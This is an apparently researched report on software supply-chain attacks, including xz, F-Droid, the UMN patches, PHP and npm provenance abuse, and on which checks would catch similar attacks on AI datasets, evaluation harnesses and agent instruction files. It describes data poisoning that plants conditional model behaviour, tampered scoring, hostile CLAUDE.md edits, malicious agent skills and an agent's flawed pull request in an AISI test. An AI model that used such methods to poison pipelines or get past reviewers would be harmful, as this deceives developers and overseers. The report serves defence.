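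The experts also disagree about whether xz was new. Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, calls it the first deliberate and nearly successful attempt to put malicious code in a widely used open-source library. Scott considers it a more sophisticated version of a familiar kind of attack. The event-stream attack supports his view, because it delivered malicious code to its targets in 2018.

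For AI pipelines, the xz case is direct evidence that a lone maintainer may hand authority to a stranger who does good work, and that reviewers may then miss a harmful code change. It isn't evidence that a change in a model's behavior would pass review or survive training. The case justifies precautions, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a similar attack on an AI pipeline is.

### Where the argument is weakest

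For training data, the weakest premise is that useful work alone earns authority, which is true mainly of public curated datasets. Developers often keep their data sources secret, so it's hard to know how much influence the maintainer of such a dataset would have.

An attacker who controlled evaluation software could influence a company's choice of model, but couldn't give a model a new behavior. Reviewers might well accept a subtle scoring error, since accidental ones have lasted for years. Cesarano and Monperrus count required benchmark scores among the things that determine which version a company releases. The attacker could still only make the company's existing models look better or worse than they are, and would have to hope that one already had the flaw they wanted.

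An attacker probably wouldn't wait years to change shared instructions, because readers can see the change, maintainers can undo it, and attackers can publish their own skills with almost no preparation. The wait might still be worthwhile for someone who wanted to add a slight commercial or political preference to a file that thousands of agents read.

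## Which checks have caught attacks

People and tools can check for malicious changes to shared software at three points. Before a project accepts a change, its maintainers can reject it or deny its author the access needed to make it. Once the change is in the official files, other developers may still find it before a release. After a release, the change reaches users, and checks can only limit the damage.

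Checks also differ in what they examine. Reviewers and programs that scan for suspicious patterns look at the contents of a change. A maintainer who refuses to grant authority judges the person asking, and doesn't need to understand any code. Comparing two copies that should be identical can reveal a change that nobody yet understands. Users rarely look at the code, but they may notice that a program has become slow or prints odd warnings.

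### Refusing a stranger's request

*Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024), published on 15 April 2024, seventeen days after Freund's public warning about xz, describes a similar approach to a JavaScript project. A council at the OpenJS Foundation had received a series of similar emails under different names but with overlapping GitHub-linked addresses. The emails urged the foundation to update one of its popular projects to "address any critical vulnerabilities", without naming any. The senders also wanted to become maintainers, although they had done little for the project.

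The foundation gave none of them access. Its staff recognized a similar pattern in two projects hosted elsewhere and alerted those projects' leaders and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

The foundation refused so early that nobody had to recognize a backdoor, and there is no harmful code to show what the senders wanted. The emails resemble the pressure on Collin, and Ginn and Arasaratnam call them a credible takeover attempt, but the evidence of intent is circumstantial.

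The senders' weak record made them easier to refuse than Jia Tan. The emails also went to a council whose members could discuss them, while Collin faced his critics almost alone. Arasaratnam told The Record that he found it hard to imagine how a single maintainer could defend a project against a state (*Researchers stop ‘credible takeover attempt’ similar to XZ Utils backdoor incident*).

### The F-Droid search change

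The maintainers of F-Droid, the Android app catalog, received a harmful change months before anyone found the flaw in it. Risky Biz News (2024) dates the attempt to June 2020. A new contributor offered to improve the app's search, which users had often asked for. The code contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a flaw that can let someone send commands to a program's database through ordinary input such as a search term.

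404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* quotes the discussion at length. The contributor kept asking when the maintainers would merge the change. Other users joined in, and one argued that it didn't need to be perfect, only better than the existing search. Hans-Christoph Steiner, one of the maintainers, replied that search had always been poor, so there was no sudden crisis and they had "time to get this right". He was worried then about breaking the app for tens of thousands of people, not about an attack. He found the vulnerability only when he had time to audit the code.

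Steiner wondered at the time whether someone had planted the flaw or whether he was just paranoid. By 2024 he leaned toward thinking it was deliberate. He wrote on Mastodon, according to SecurityWeek's *XZ Utils Backdoor Attack Brings Another Similar Incident to Light*, that the contributor had deleted their account in response to the review and that random new accounts had pushed for the change. Others thought it was an honest mistake. Steiner agrees that a mistake is quite plausible, but adds that this would also make it a good cover story.

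Neither of his reasons is strong. The contributor had already complained angrily about the delays and threatened to leave, and a frustrated volunteer might delete an account too. F-Droid's review clearly caught a vulnerability, but the vulnerability may not have been a deliberate attack.

Steiner's refusal to hurry was F-Droid's main protection. He considers the project very lucky to have spotted the flaw before giving in to the pressure.

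Maintainers and their tools also stopped two attempts in 2026 before the changes were accepted. An AI reviewer rejected the altered CLAUDE.md file, and the maintainer closed the pull request from the agent in AISI's test after Demir had examined the code. As with OpenJS and F-Droid, nobody behind these attempts had any standing in the project.

### An experiment on Linux reviewers

Reported attacks can't show how often reviewers miss a planted flaw. Measuring that requires submitting flaws on purpose and counting how many get through. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried this on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They called their patches "hypocrite commits" because each appeared to fix something while making something else worse.

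Wu and Lu (2020) explain in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they used software to find three places in the kernel where a vulnerability was missing just one condition. They then found three real minor bugs and wrote a fix of fewer than five lines for each that would also supply the missing condition. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu would immediately point out the problem and offer a correct fix, so that no flawed code entered the kernel.

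The final numbers are smaller and less clear than this plan suggests. A timeline from the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, quoted in a message by Cook (2021), lists five patches sent under false identities between 4 and 21 August. One was an ordinary bug fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. Another was valid because they failed to insert the bug they intended. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of these three, but they turned down at least one for a reason other than its bug, according to an LWN article quoted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

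Wu and Lu write that the maintainers agreed not to proceed in all three cases, which, given the procedure, implies that the maintainers had first approved the patches. LWN's conflicting account is more reliable because, by the time it appeared, the researchers had released a summary of the patches that others could check against the public emails. The board also found that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

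Three patches are too few to establish a success rate. A review process that stopped only half of such patches would still stop all three one time in eight. The experiment also tested only small changes from strangers, whom reviewers have the most reason to distrust.

Wu and Lu also collected 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, but this evidence received less attention. In *An update on the UMN affair*, the kernel developer Al Viro, writing as viro (2021), asked why anyone should expect a malicious patch to be easier to spot than an innocent one with a bug in it. If he is right, the 138 patches are stronger evidence that review can miss attacks than the three stopped patches are that it catches them. But they don't show how often review fails either, because nobody counted the buggy patches that reviewers had turned down.

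### The dispute over consent

The researchers had deceived volunteers and used their time without asking them. They hadn't applied for ethics approval beforehand because they didn't think they were studying people. The university's ethics board later gave them a formal exemption. The researchers apologized for wasting the maintainers' time but wrote that they had found no better way to run the study.

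In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), readers argued about the ethics of submitting bad patches as an experiment. One of four researchers who had complained to the conference that accepted the paper wrote that a harmful experiment without consent is unethical even if the only harm is lost time, and that intentional deception makes it worse. Another reader thought that comparing a bad patch to medical experiments on unwilling patients trivialized those experiments. He pointed out that companies routinely test their own staff with fake phishing messages.

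The argument became a crisis because someone else at the university posted an unrelated, buggy patch on 6 April 2021. One kernel developer questioned it the next day, and another rejected it the day after, LWN reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, assumed the experiment was still going on. He announced that the kernel would stop taking the university's contributions and prepared to remove 190 of its earlier patches.

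In fact the patch came from an experimental bug-finding tool, and its author had not meant to deceive anyone. More than 80 developers helped re-review the university's old contributions. Most were acceptable, and Kroah-Hartman removed 37, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. None of the three planted bugs got into the kernel, but they led to weeks of work for dozens of people because reviewers could no longer assume good faith.

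The advisory board published its report on 5 May 2021. It recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers who work with the kernel community. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota called the project "inappropriately designed" and accepted the findings, apart from one missing email address used by a visiting student. The researchers withdrew the paper.

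### Two copies that should have matched

The 2003 attempt on Linux bypassed patch review. The kernel's official source was then kept in BitKeeper, a version control program made by BitMover. Some developers used a different program, CVS, so BitMover also published a CVS copy of the source.

Larry McVoy of BitMover didn't trust the public server that held the copy. Every night, his software calculated a checksum, a short value derived from a file's contents, for the files on that server and for the company's internal copy. If the two differed, it emailed the staff.

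On 5 November 2003, an automatic comparison flagged one file in a public copy of the Linux kernel source. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, told the kernel mailing list that someone had edited the public copy directly. The file's history listed three changes from the day before under the name of kernel developer David Miller, who denied making them. The changes lacked the reference that BitMover's export process adds to every genuine change. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* attributes the discovery to this missing reference, but in McVoy's account the automatic comparison flagged the file first.

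McVoy had already repaired the file and wrote that it was "not a big deal", not realizing that the change was a backdoor. Another developer asked out of curiosity what had changed, and McVoy posted the two added lines. Within half an hour, several readers had worked out what they did. One line seemed to check whether the user was the system's administrator, but it had a single equals sign where a comparison needs two. In the C programming language, that made the user the administrator.

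The comparison had therefore removed the backdoor before anyone understood it. McVoy estimated that less than 24 hours passed between the first change and the repair.

The developers disagreed about how dangerous the change had been. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said it could not have reached a release, because he took changes only from BitKeeper or from emailed patches, and would have read any patch to such a central file. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, thought a distribution might have built its kernel from the CVS copy. McVoy worried that an innocent CVS user might have sent in a patch that included the altered lines. Torvalds's answer depends on a reader noticing one missing character, which McVoy had just failed to do.

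A comparison like this works only if the attacker can't change both copies. Ts'o pointed out in the same discussion that someone could email Torvalds a subtle patch under a trusted developer's name. If Torvalds accepted it, the official source and the CVS copy would both contain the flaw, and the checksums would match. The comparison would also miss any harmful change that a real maintainer merges openly.

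Comparing xz's release archive with its repository would have shown Jia Tan's build script, but alongside many harmless differences. McVoy's two copies were supposed to be identical, so a single mismatch was enough to make him investigate.

Mismatches can also produce false alarms. In June 2025 Torvalds noticed that commits in a routine submission from Kees Cook, a long-standing kernel developer, had been altered in strange ways. Some named Torvalds as the committer, although he hadn't committed those versions. Administrators blocked Cook's account for a few days at most. LWN reports that the cause was an accident with Git, the version control program that the kernel now uses. Cook's reputation did not exempt him from the check, and a defense against someone like Jia Tan would also have to apply to trusted developers.

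### The PHP commits

The developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, found a backdoor by reading changes that were already in the official source code. People with commit access could add changes without prior approval, and colleagues reviewed them afterward.

On 28 March 2021, an attacker made a commit to PHP under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, the language's creator. The commit was labeled as a typo fix, but it let anyone run code on a server by putting the code in a particular part of a web request. The maintainer Nikita Popov said the team noticed it during a routine review of recent commits, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). The times in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) show that the attacker added it at 03:58 UTC and Popov removed it at 09:16, a little over five hours later.

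Later that day the attacker put the backdoor back, this time under Popov's name. Another developer, Levi Morrison, removed it. The affected branch wasn't due for release until the end of the year, so no released version contained the code.

Finding the backdoor was easier than finding out how it got there. Anyone with access can put any author name on a Git commit. Popov first blocked Lerdorf's account, but later acknowledged that this made little sense because any account could have been responsible. After the second commit, he checked the server's access records, which listed the genuine commits from around the same time but neither of the malicious ones. He therefore announced in PHP's *Changes to Git commit workflow* (2021) that someone had probably broken into the server.

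Popov withdrew that theory on 6 April. He hadn't known that the server also accepted changes through a second route, protected only by a password. In a follow-up message to PHP developers, he published the records for that route. They show the attacker trying a few usernames and getting in as soon as one was right, which suggests that the attacker already had the passwords. Popov suspected that the user database had leaked, but couldn't explain why an attacker with the database would need to guess usernames.

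PHP moved its official source to GitHub, required a second login step for its developers, and reset everyone's passwords.

The case is encouraging for review after acceptance, but PHP.Watch notes that the attacker made little effort to hide the backdoor, and that such code labelled "typo fix" was bound to attract attention. A harmful change with a believable purpose, from a colleague who could answer questions about it, would have been much harder to notice.

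### Checks that worked only after release

In several other cases, every earlier check failed or didn't exist, and the malicious version reached users. This happened with event-stream, xz, Amazon Q, postmark-mcp, Axios and the backdoored LiteLLM release of 2026.

The table compares the cases where the public record shows which check worked. The "Luck" ratings are judgments of how far each outcome depended on something nobody had arranged.

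| Case | Route to authority | Check that worked | Stage | Time to discovery | Part played by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | None granted; direct edit of a public copy | Automatic comparison, then readers | Before release | Under 24 hours | Small |
| event-stream, 2018 | Maintainer handed over control | User noticed a warning | After release | About 7 weeks, to removal | Large |
| F-Droid, 2020 (intent uncertain) | None; proposed change | Maintainer's audit | Before acceptance | Months | Moderate |
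| Minnesota test patches, 2020 | None; proposed changes | Maintainers' review, not always because of the bug | Before acceptance | Not reported | Unclear |
| PHP, 2021 | Someone else's login | Colleagues reading new commits | After acceptance, before release | About 5 hours | Small |
| xz, 2024 | Earned through useful work | User investigated processor use | After release | 33 days | Large |
| OpenJS, 2024 (intent uncertain) | None; asked to be maintainers | Refusal of access | Before any change | Not reported | Small |
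| Amazon Q, 2025 | Overly permissive token | Outside researchers' report | After release | Not reported | Large |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Registered an unused name | Automated scan | After release | About 8 days at most | Small |
| CLAUDE.md, 2026 | None; proposed change | AI reviewer | Before acceptance | First review | Small |
| Axios, 2026 | Hijacked account | Users noticed | After release | Under an hour | Small |
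| AISI's agent, July 2026 | None; proposed change | Passer-by tested the code, then maintainer refused | Before acceptance | Within 34 hours | Large |

### What the cases have in common

Projects have done well against people with no authority. Maintainers could say no to them, and in most of these cases did so without knowing for certain what those people intended. In the Linux and PHP attacks, the intruders skipped the normal process and so left traces that others could find, either a file that didn't match or a commit that nobody recognized as their own.

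The two attackers who received control from a maintainer, right9ctrl and Jia Tan, both got malicious code to users. Nobody had reason to ask how their changes got in. Their attacks lasted for weeks and came to light through unintended side effects. If right9ctrl had avoided an outdated function, or if Jia Tan's code had run a little faster, the discoveries might have come much later.

Two cases can't prove that granted authority made the difference, since these attackers also hid their code better than the one who attacked PHP. But there is reason to expect the same result again. Refusing a request can't help once a maintainer has accepted it, and comparing copies doesn't help if they all contain the change. The attack can then be caught only by reading the code, by scanning it or by luck.

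Most of the successful checks were also outside the attacker's control. McVoy's comparison used a copy on BitMover's own machines. Freund, Koi and Demir had no role in the projects they examined and didn't need anyone's permission to look. By contrast, Jia Tan had taken over the reports from Google's bug-finding service for xz, and the Axios attackers used the maintainer's account to delete users' warnings. Checks are therefore more useful when the people who run a project can't turn them off.

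Automated scanning has one clear success against an attack from a package's own publisher, a weaker record than its popularity would suggest. Scanners also find many look-alike packages and malicious skills, which the table leaves out. Those are mostly crude copies of known malware, so catching them is little evidence that scanners would catch a backdoor designed for one project.

### Why there is no detection rate

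A detection rate is the number of attacks caught divided by the number attempted, and a list of caught attacks gives only the first number. Suppose that attackers make twenty attempts, and that checks catch five within a day and never catch the rest. The public list would look the same if attackers had made only five attempts and the checks had caught them all within a day.

The times to discovery have the same problem. They exclude attacks that are still hidden, which would have the longest times. If the buyer of Essential Plugin had waited another year before activating the backdoor, the attack might not be on any list of known attacks yet.

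Attacks that were stopped early also go unrecorded, which biases the record in the opposite direction. A maintainer who turns down a suspicious patch usually has no reason to announce it. Steiner spoke publicly about F-Droid nearly four years after the event, because xz reminded him of it, and the OpenJS alert also followed the news about xz. There may be many more refusals like these. Some of the people refused would turn out to be honest contributors with bad manners or bad code, and counting them as attackers would make review look more effective than it is.

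Measuring how often reviewers catch planted flaws requires knowing how many were planted. That number is known for the Minnesota experiment but not for the real cases. A larger version of the experiment could be run with consent if a project's leaders agreed in advance and the reviewers knew that a test might come, but not when. Companies test their staff with fake phishing messages in roughly this way. The experiment would still measure only how reviewers treat strangers. Testing how they treat someone they trust would require a long-standing maintainer to plant the flaws and later explain why to their colleagues.

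## Applying those checks to data, evaluations and instructions

Nobody can calculate from the known attacks how often a safeguard works, but reviewing those attacks can suggest what each safeguard would have changed. The table shows what six common safeguards could check in AI material. Most entries extend software practice to AI, and few have been tested on AI material.

| Safeguard | Dataset | Evaluation harness | Instruction file |
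|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | Added or removed entries, and the rules for choosing them | Changes to prompts, answer keys and scoring code | Every edited line |
| Comparison with the source | Whether the published script, run on the saved raw data, gives the same files | Whether the installed package matches the repository | Whether the agent loads the approved text |
| Signing and provenance | Who published this version, and from what raw data | Which account and build job produced the package | Who published this version |
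| Waiting period | Reports of problems before training starts | Unexplained shifts in scores between versions | Odd behavior in a trial run |
| Contributor monitoring | A sudden rise in one account's share of the entries | A newcomer's growing control over scoring code | One publisher posting many near-identical skills |
| AI reviewer | Entries that look hostile or out of place | Changes that affect scores without a stated reason | Orders to hide actions or send data elsewhere |

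### A second person's approval

Sites such as GitHub let a project require that someone other than the author approve each change. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) discusses this rule among measures that might have disrupted the xz attack. The rule works best against stolen access. For example, the Amazon Q attacker committed a change directly with an overly permissive token. Under this rule, the attacker would have needed another person's approval, unless the token could override the rule.

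The rule would have done less against Jia Tan, because other people did approve Jia Tan's work. In November 2021, another project, libarchive, accepted Jia Tan's change, which replaced a safer text-printing function with a less safe one. Lins and colleagues don't know whether this was part of the attack. In July 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz project approved the change that turned off testing of the feature the backdoor later used. A bot had labeled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz and had contributed to it before. The approval therefore rested largely on Jia Tan's standing, which the attacker had spent nearly two years building.

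In xz, the second person would have been Collin, who read Jia Tan's commits closely and still missed the backdoor. The malicious build script also never entered the repository, so a rule that covered only commits wouldn't have applied to it. The rule would have had to require approval of the release archive as well.

Many projects can't require a second person to review changes because they have only one maintainer. Among AI materials, this rule suits instruction files best because they are short and readable. Harmful dataset entries can look harmless, so a second reviewer may learn more from the rules for selecting entries than from the entries themselves.

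### Comparing a release with its source

Most users install a ready-made program and never see its source code. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes reproducible builds as an independent way to verify the path from source code to finished program. An outsider builds the program from the published source and compares the result with the official file. If an attacker has broken into the build server and added something, the two files will differ.

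This check would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because distributions built xz from Jia Tan's altered release archive. As Lins and colleagues point out, a reproducible build doesn't help when it starts from a compromised archive.

One recommendation is that distributions build directly from a project's repository. That would have stopped this version of the attack, because the repository alone produced a clean library. To make the attack work, Jia Tan would have had to commit the malicious build script to the repository, where others could read it. But few packages were built this way in 2024. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server programs depend on, and found that only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. For another nine, they couldn't determine exactly where the code came from.

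*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each phase of a build in its own restricted environment. Compiling a program should require its source code but not its test files, so the compile phase would have no access to them. Because Jia Tan had hidden the backdoor in the test files, this separation would have stopped the script from adding it to the library, even in a build from Jia Tan's archive.

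If a dataset's maintainer publishes the raw data and the script that filters it, outsiders can check the dataset by rerunning the script. This would expose an entry that someone had added by hand, but not poisoned entries already in the raw data or a biased rule in the script. Outsiders can't check a model's weights by rebuilding them, because two training runs give different numbers even when nobody has tampered with them.

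Comparing the current text of agent instructions with the approved text would reveal whether a supplier had rewritten a tool description after approval. This check would have missed the financial skill on ClawHub that fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website each time, because the installed file never changed.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes a checksum from its contents and uses a secret key to turn the checksum into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The signature doesn't verify what the file does or what its signer intends. Both backdoored xz archives had genuine signatures from Jia Tan.

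Enyedi describes two newer systems that record more about how a publisher made a file. Sigstore replaces permanent keys with short-lived ones tied to a login, and lists signatures in a public log. SLSA is a standard for provenance records, which list the service that built a file, the build instructions and the dependencies used. With "trusted publishing", the npm registry accepts releases from a project's automated build job, so nobody has to store a publishing password that an attacker could steal.

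On 9 September 2026, an attack on dforge-mcp, an npm package that connects AI agents to other software, showed the limits of provenance records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the findings of the security company CloudSEK. An attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes and changed the release job to publish without anyone's involvement. The project's real build system then produced a malicious package with a valid provenance record, which correctly named the attacker's commit as the source.

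The package would have passed npm's signature check. CloudSEK notes that provenance shows where an artefact was built, but not whether its source was trustworthy. The package was the latest version for about 35 minutes, and CloudSEK found no evidence that it led to a successful attack on any organization.

HeroDevs' *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that in May 2026 attackers also published 84 malicious versions of packages from the TanStack project, all with valid SLSA records. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, again with valid provenance.

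Trusted publishing also had a flaw. It identified a trusted repository by name instead of by a permanent number, so anyone who claimed an abandoned name could have published to more than 1,500 packages, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). GitHub shipped a fix on 2 October, almost four months after researchers reported the problem (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

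Signing is still useful when someone alters a file between the publisher and the user. A signed list of checksums would protect a dataset's users from an outsider who bought a lapsed web address and replaced the images there, but not from the dataset's own maintainer. Provenance records also help investigators after an attack, who can use them to trace a malicious release to the commit it came from.

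Official guidance relies heavily on these tools. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly advised organizations to track where AI data came from, use checksums to confirm that it hasn't changed, and sign approved revisions. The same spring, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool, which covers all of a model's files with one signature so that a user can detect a replaced file.

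Both are voluntary and depend on records of origin, which few public datasets come with. A signature on a dataset of unknown origin would provide little information about its contents.

### Waiting before adopting an update

Under a waiting rule, an organization installs a new version only after it has been public for a set time, in the hope that someone else finds any problem first. A seven-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of Axios, arrayref and dforge-mcp, none of which remained current for more than about three hours. It would probably have kept out the malicious TanStack versions too, since outside researchers noticed that attack within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

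Seven days would have been too short for xz, which took 33 days to discover, or for event-stream, which took about seven weeks. The buyer of Essential Plugin waited almost eight months before using the backdoor.

Even so, most Linux servers escaped the xz backdoor largely because of a longer wait. Debian's stable version takes new software only after it has spent time in the preview branches, and the backdoored xz never got past those. But a delay helps only if someone examines the software in the meantime. The wait worked against xz only because Freund was using a preview version and investigated what he saw. TanStack's developers acknowledged that the attack on their project could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

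Waiting also delays security fixes. An organization can exempt urgent fixes from the rule, but Jia Tan's allies promoted the second backdoored version as a fix for errors. AI agents make the rule harder to apply by hand. Adebayo reports that Bloom Security, the company that found the trusted publishing flaw, measured AI agents installing about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. At that rate, the installation software has to enforce the wait.

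A dataset can go unused for a year without anyone noticing the conditional behavior it would produce, because that behavior appears only in a model trained on the data. Waiting would therefore help only if someone used the time to examine the data or train a small test model on it.

### Watching how contributors behave

Software can also look for unusual patterns in who contributes what, and when. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) examined Jia Tan's record for signs that such software might have caught. Between January 2022 and June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time a commit touched a file, compared with 47 for Collin. Jia Tan's influence over the code, measured by how many files and fellow authors the account was connected to, peaked around the time of the malicious changes.

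The researchers also sorted Jia Tan's GitHub messages by features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone. The messages separated best into two groups, and the researchers suggest this might mean two people wrote them. This is weak evidence, because the method always divides messages into groups, and one person may write differently when announcing a release than when arguing about a bug.

Welsh and colleagues propose a monitoring system but haven't built or tested one. They already knew which contributor to examine and compared that person mainly with a single colleague. A useful test would run the same measurements on thousands of honest contributors and count how many looked equally strange. Many probably would, since people change jobs, take on bigger tasks and work at odd hours.

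Monitoring is better at catching attackers in a hurry. It would easily pick out an account like Kai Gritun's, or a publisher who uploads dozens of near-identical skills. In the event-stream case, there would have been little activity to monitor, because the attacker did very little on the project before the attack.

### AI tools as reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change, often with some of the surrounding code, and recommends accepting or blocking it. One such reviewer refused the hostile edits to a CLAUDE.md file in February 2026, but automated scanners on ClawHub let through the five skills that Unit 42 later reported. Controlled tests give a better idea of how often these tools catch attacks and how often they raise false alarms.

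In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer called PRGuard and tested it on flawed pull requests they had reconstructed mostly from real security fixes. The harmless comparison cases contained the complete fix. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tests scanners for agent skills on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. *SkillVetBench* (2026) reports a smaller test of its developers' own AI judge.

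*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that checks program changes without using a language model. Lily runs the changed program on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm if the program makes a combination of requests to the operating system that is unusual for that program and that the previous version didn't make on the same input.

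| Tool | Material | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | Pull requests | 43 of 63 (68%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | Pull requests | 49 of 63 (78%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Lily | Commits | 90% of runs | 0.2% of runs |
| Lily | Releases | 83% of runs | 4.3% of runs |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | Agent skills | 92.7% | 1,465 of 4,000 (37%) |
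| Snyk's scanner | Agent skills | 28.7% | 82 of 4,000 (2%) |
| VirusTotal | Agent skills | 21.6% | 4 of 4,000 (0.1%) |
| SkillVetBench's judge | Agent skills | 78 of 78 | 0 of 22 |

False alarms matter more than these percentages suggest, because attacks are rare. If a company received 10,000 pull requests a week, about as many as Datadog receives, and ten were malicious, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 would block about seven of the ten and roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be an attack. The real rate of false alarms may be lower, since security fixes look more like attacks than most ordinary changes. At Lily's false-alarm rate for commits, there would be about 20 false alarms.

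Skill scanners have the same trade-off. Language models can recognize a harmful request written in ordinary English, but they may also flag honest skills, many of which install programs or ask for passwords. Scanners that look for known signs of malware rarely flag honest skills, but they miss most malicious ones. *SkillVetBench* appears to avoid the trade-off because it reports no false alarms, but it tested only 22 harmless skills, and a true false-alarm rate as high as 13 percent could still have produced that result.

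Evidence from running a skill may help reviewers tell whether it is malicious. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), an AI reviewer that had only a skill's contents raised 21 false alarms. When it also had the results of running the skill and of an automatic code scan, it raised five and caught 85 percent of the malicious skills.

An automated reviewer can also block a flawed change without finding the flaw. Chen and colleagues ran CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 flawed pull requests. It blocked 24 but identified the actual flaw in only 16. It identified none of the seven flaws for which the evidence lay outside the files being changed. A maintainer who fixed only the problems the tool reported could then merge the real flaw.

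Patient attackers are also harder to detect. In *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026), six combinations of review tool and model caught 42 to 79 percent of planted attacks that arrived as a single change, but only 34 to 66 percent of those spread among ordinary work. The paper didn't measure false alarms.

Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have stopped the PHP backdoor and two older attacks on the file-transfer programs ProFTPD and vsFTPd. For vsFTPd, Lily narrowed 1,407 lines of changes to seven suspicious ones. The researchers don't claim it would have stopped the xz backdoor. They also suggest that the hosting site could run Lily, so that a project's maintainers couldn't turn it off.

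None of these tests covered training data or scoring programs. In Draganov's experiments, a model told exactly how a data poisoning attack worked still couldn't reliably remove the poisoned examples.

### Re-grading a sample of answers

Evaluation scores are simpler to check, because someone can regrade the same answers with different software. Suppose a harness scores 500 answers, six of them incorrectly, and an independent checker regrades 100 answers chosen at random. How likely is the checker to find at least one error?

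It is easiest to start with the chance of finding none, which requires all six errors to be among the 400 unchecked answers. The first error is there with probability 400/500. If it is, 399 of the remaining 499 places are unchecked, so the probability for the second is 399/499, and so on:

(400/500) × (399/499) × (398/498) × (397/497) × (396/496) × (395/495) ≈ 0.26

The chance of finding at least one error is therefore 1 − 0.26, or about 74 percent. Re-grading 200 answers would raise it to about 95 percent. Re-grading all 500 would find every error if the checker made no mistakes, but it would take five times as much work as the first sample.

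Six wrong scores can change the result by at most 1.2 percentage points, which matters only when two models are close or a score is near a threshold. Moving the result by six points would require at least 30 wrong scores, and a sample of 100 would catch at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. The checker should choose the sample after the scoring is finished, and the harness's maintainers shouldn't know in advance which answers it will include.

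Re-grading starts from the answers the model has already given, so it can't reveal that the harness asked the questions badly or left the solutions where the model could find them. A full independent rerun, in which a second harness puts all 500 questions to the model again, could expose both problems. But it costs more, and its results are harder to interpret because two harnesses can give different scores even when neither has been tampered with, as happened on MMLU. Neither method will reveal a faulty answer key if both harnesses use it.

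A company could reasonably re-grade a sample from every evaluation and save full reruns for the results that decide whether it releases a model.

### The cost to volunteers and newcomers

Nearly all of these checks create work for maintainers, most of whom are unpaid, because someone has to read the second reviews and investigate the alarms. In *MalTotal* (2026), an automated search of 120,000 code repositories flagged 1,553 as possibly malicious. Reviewers then checked these by hand and dismissed 502 as false alarms. A volunteer with a few free hours a week can't regularly do this much review, even if a research team can do it once.

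Lins and colleagues suggest that companies that profit from open-source software should lend developers to its maintainers in busy periods. They also argue for proper funding, partly because a maintainer with a secure income is harder to bribe. Enyedi instead proposes a shared collection of software components, certified by human reviewers, that AI coding tools would build from. This is still only a proposal, and someone would also have to pay the reviewers.

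Some safeguards would also turn honest people away. Lins and colleagues consider requiring digital proof of identity from anyone who becomes a maintainer, which would have made it harder to operate as Jia Tan. But an attacker can steal an identity or pay someone to lend one, and maintainers of privacy tools may face persecution in some countries if their names become public. Contributor monitoring would most affect people with new accounts, unusual working hours or machine-translated English, many of whom are honest newcomers from other countries.

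Discouraging newcomers is also a security risk, since Collin was vulnerable partly because he lacked help. A project can reduce this risk by letting anyone propose changes and restricting only the most dangerous powers. Publishing a release, editing the release job or turning off a test would require two people, however long either had worked on the project.
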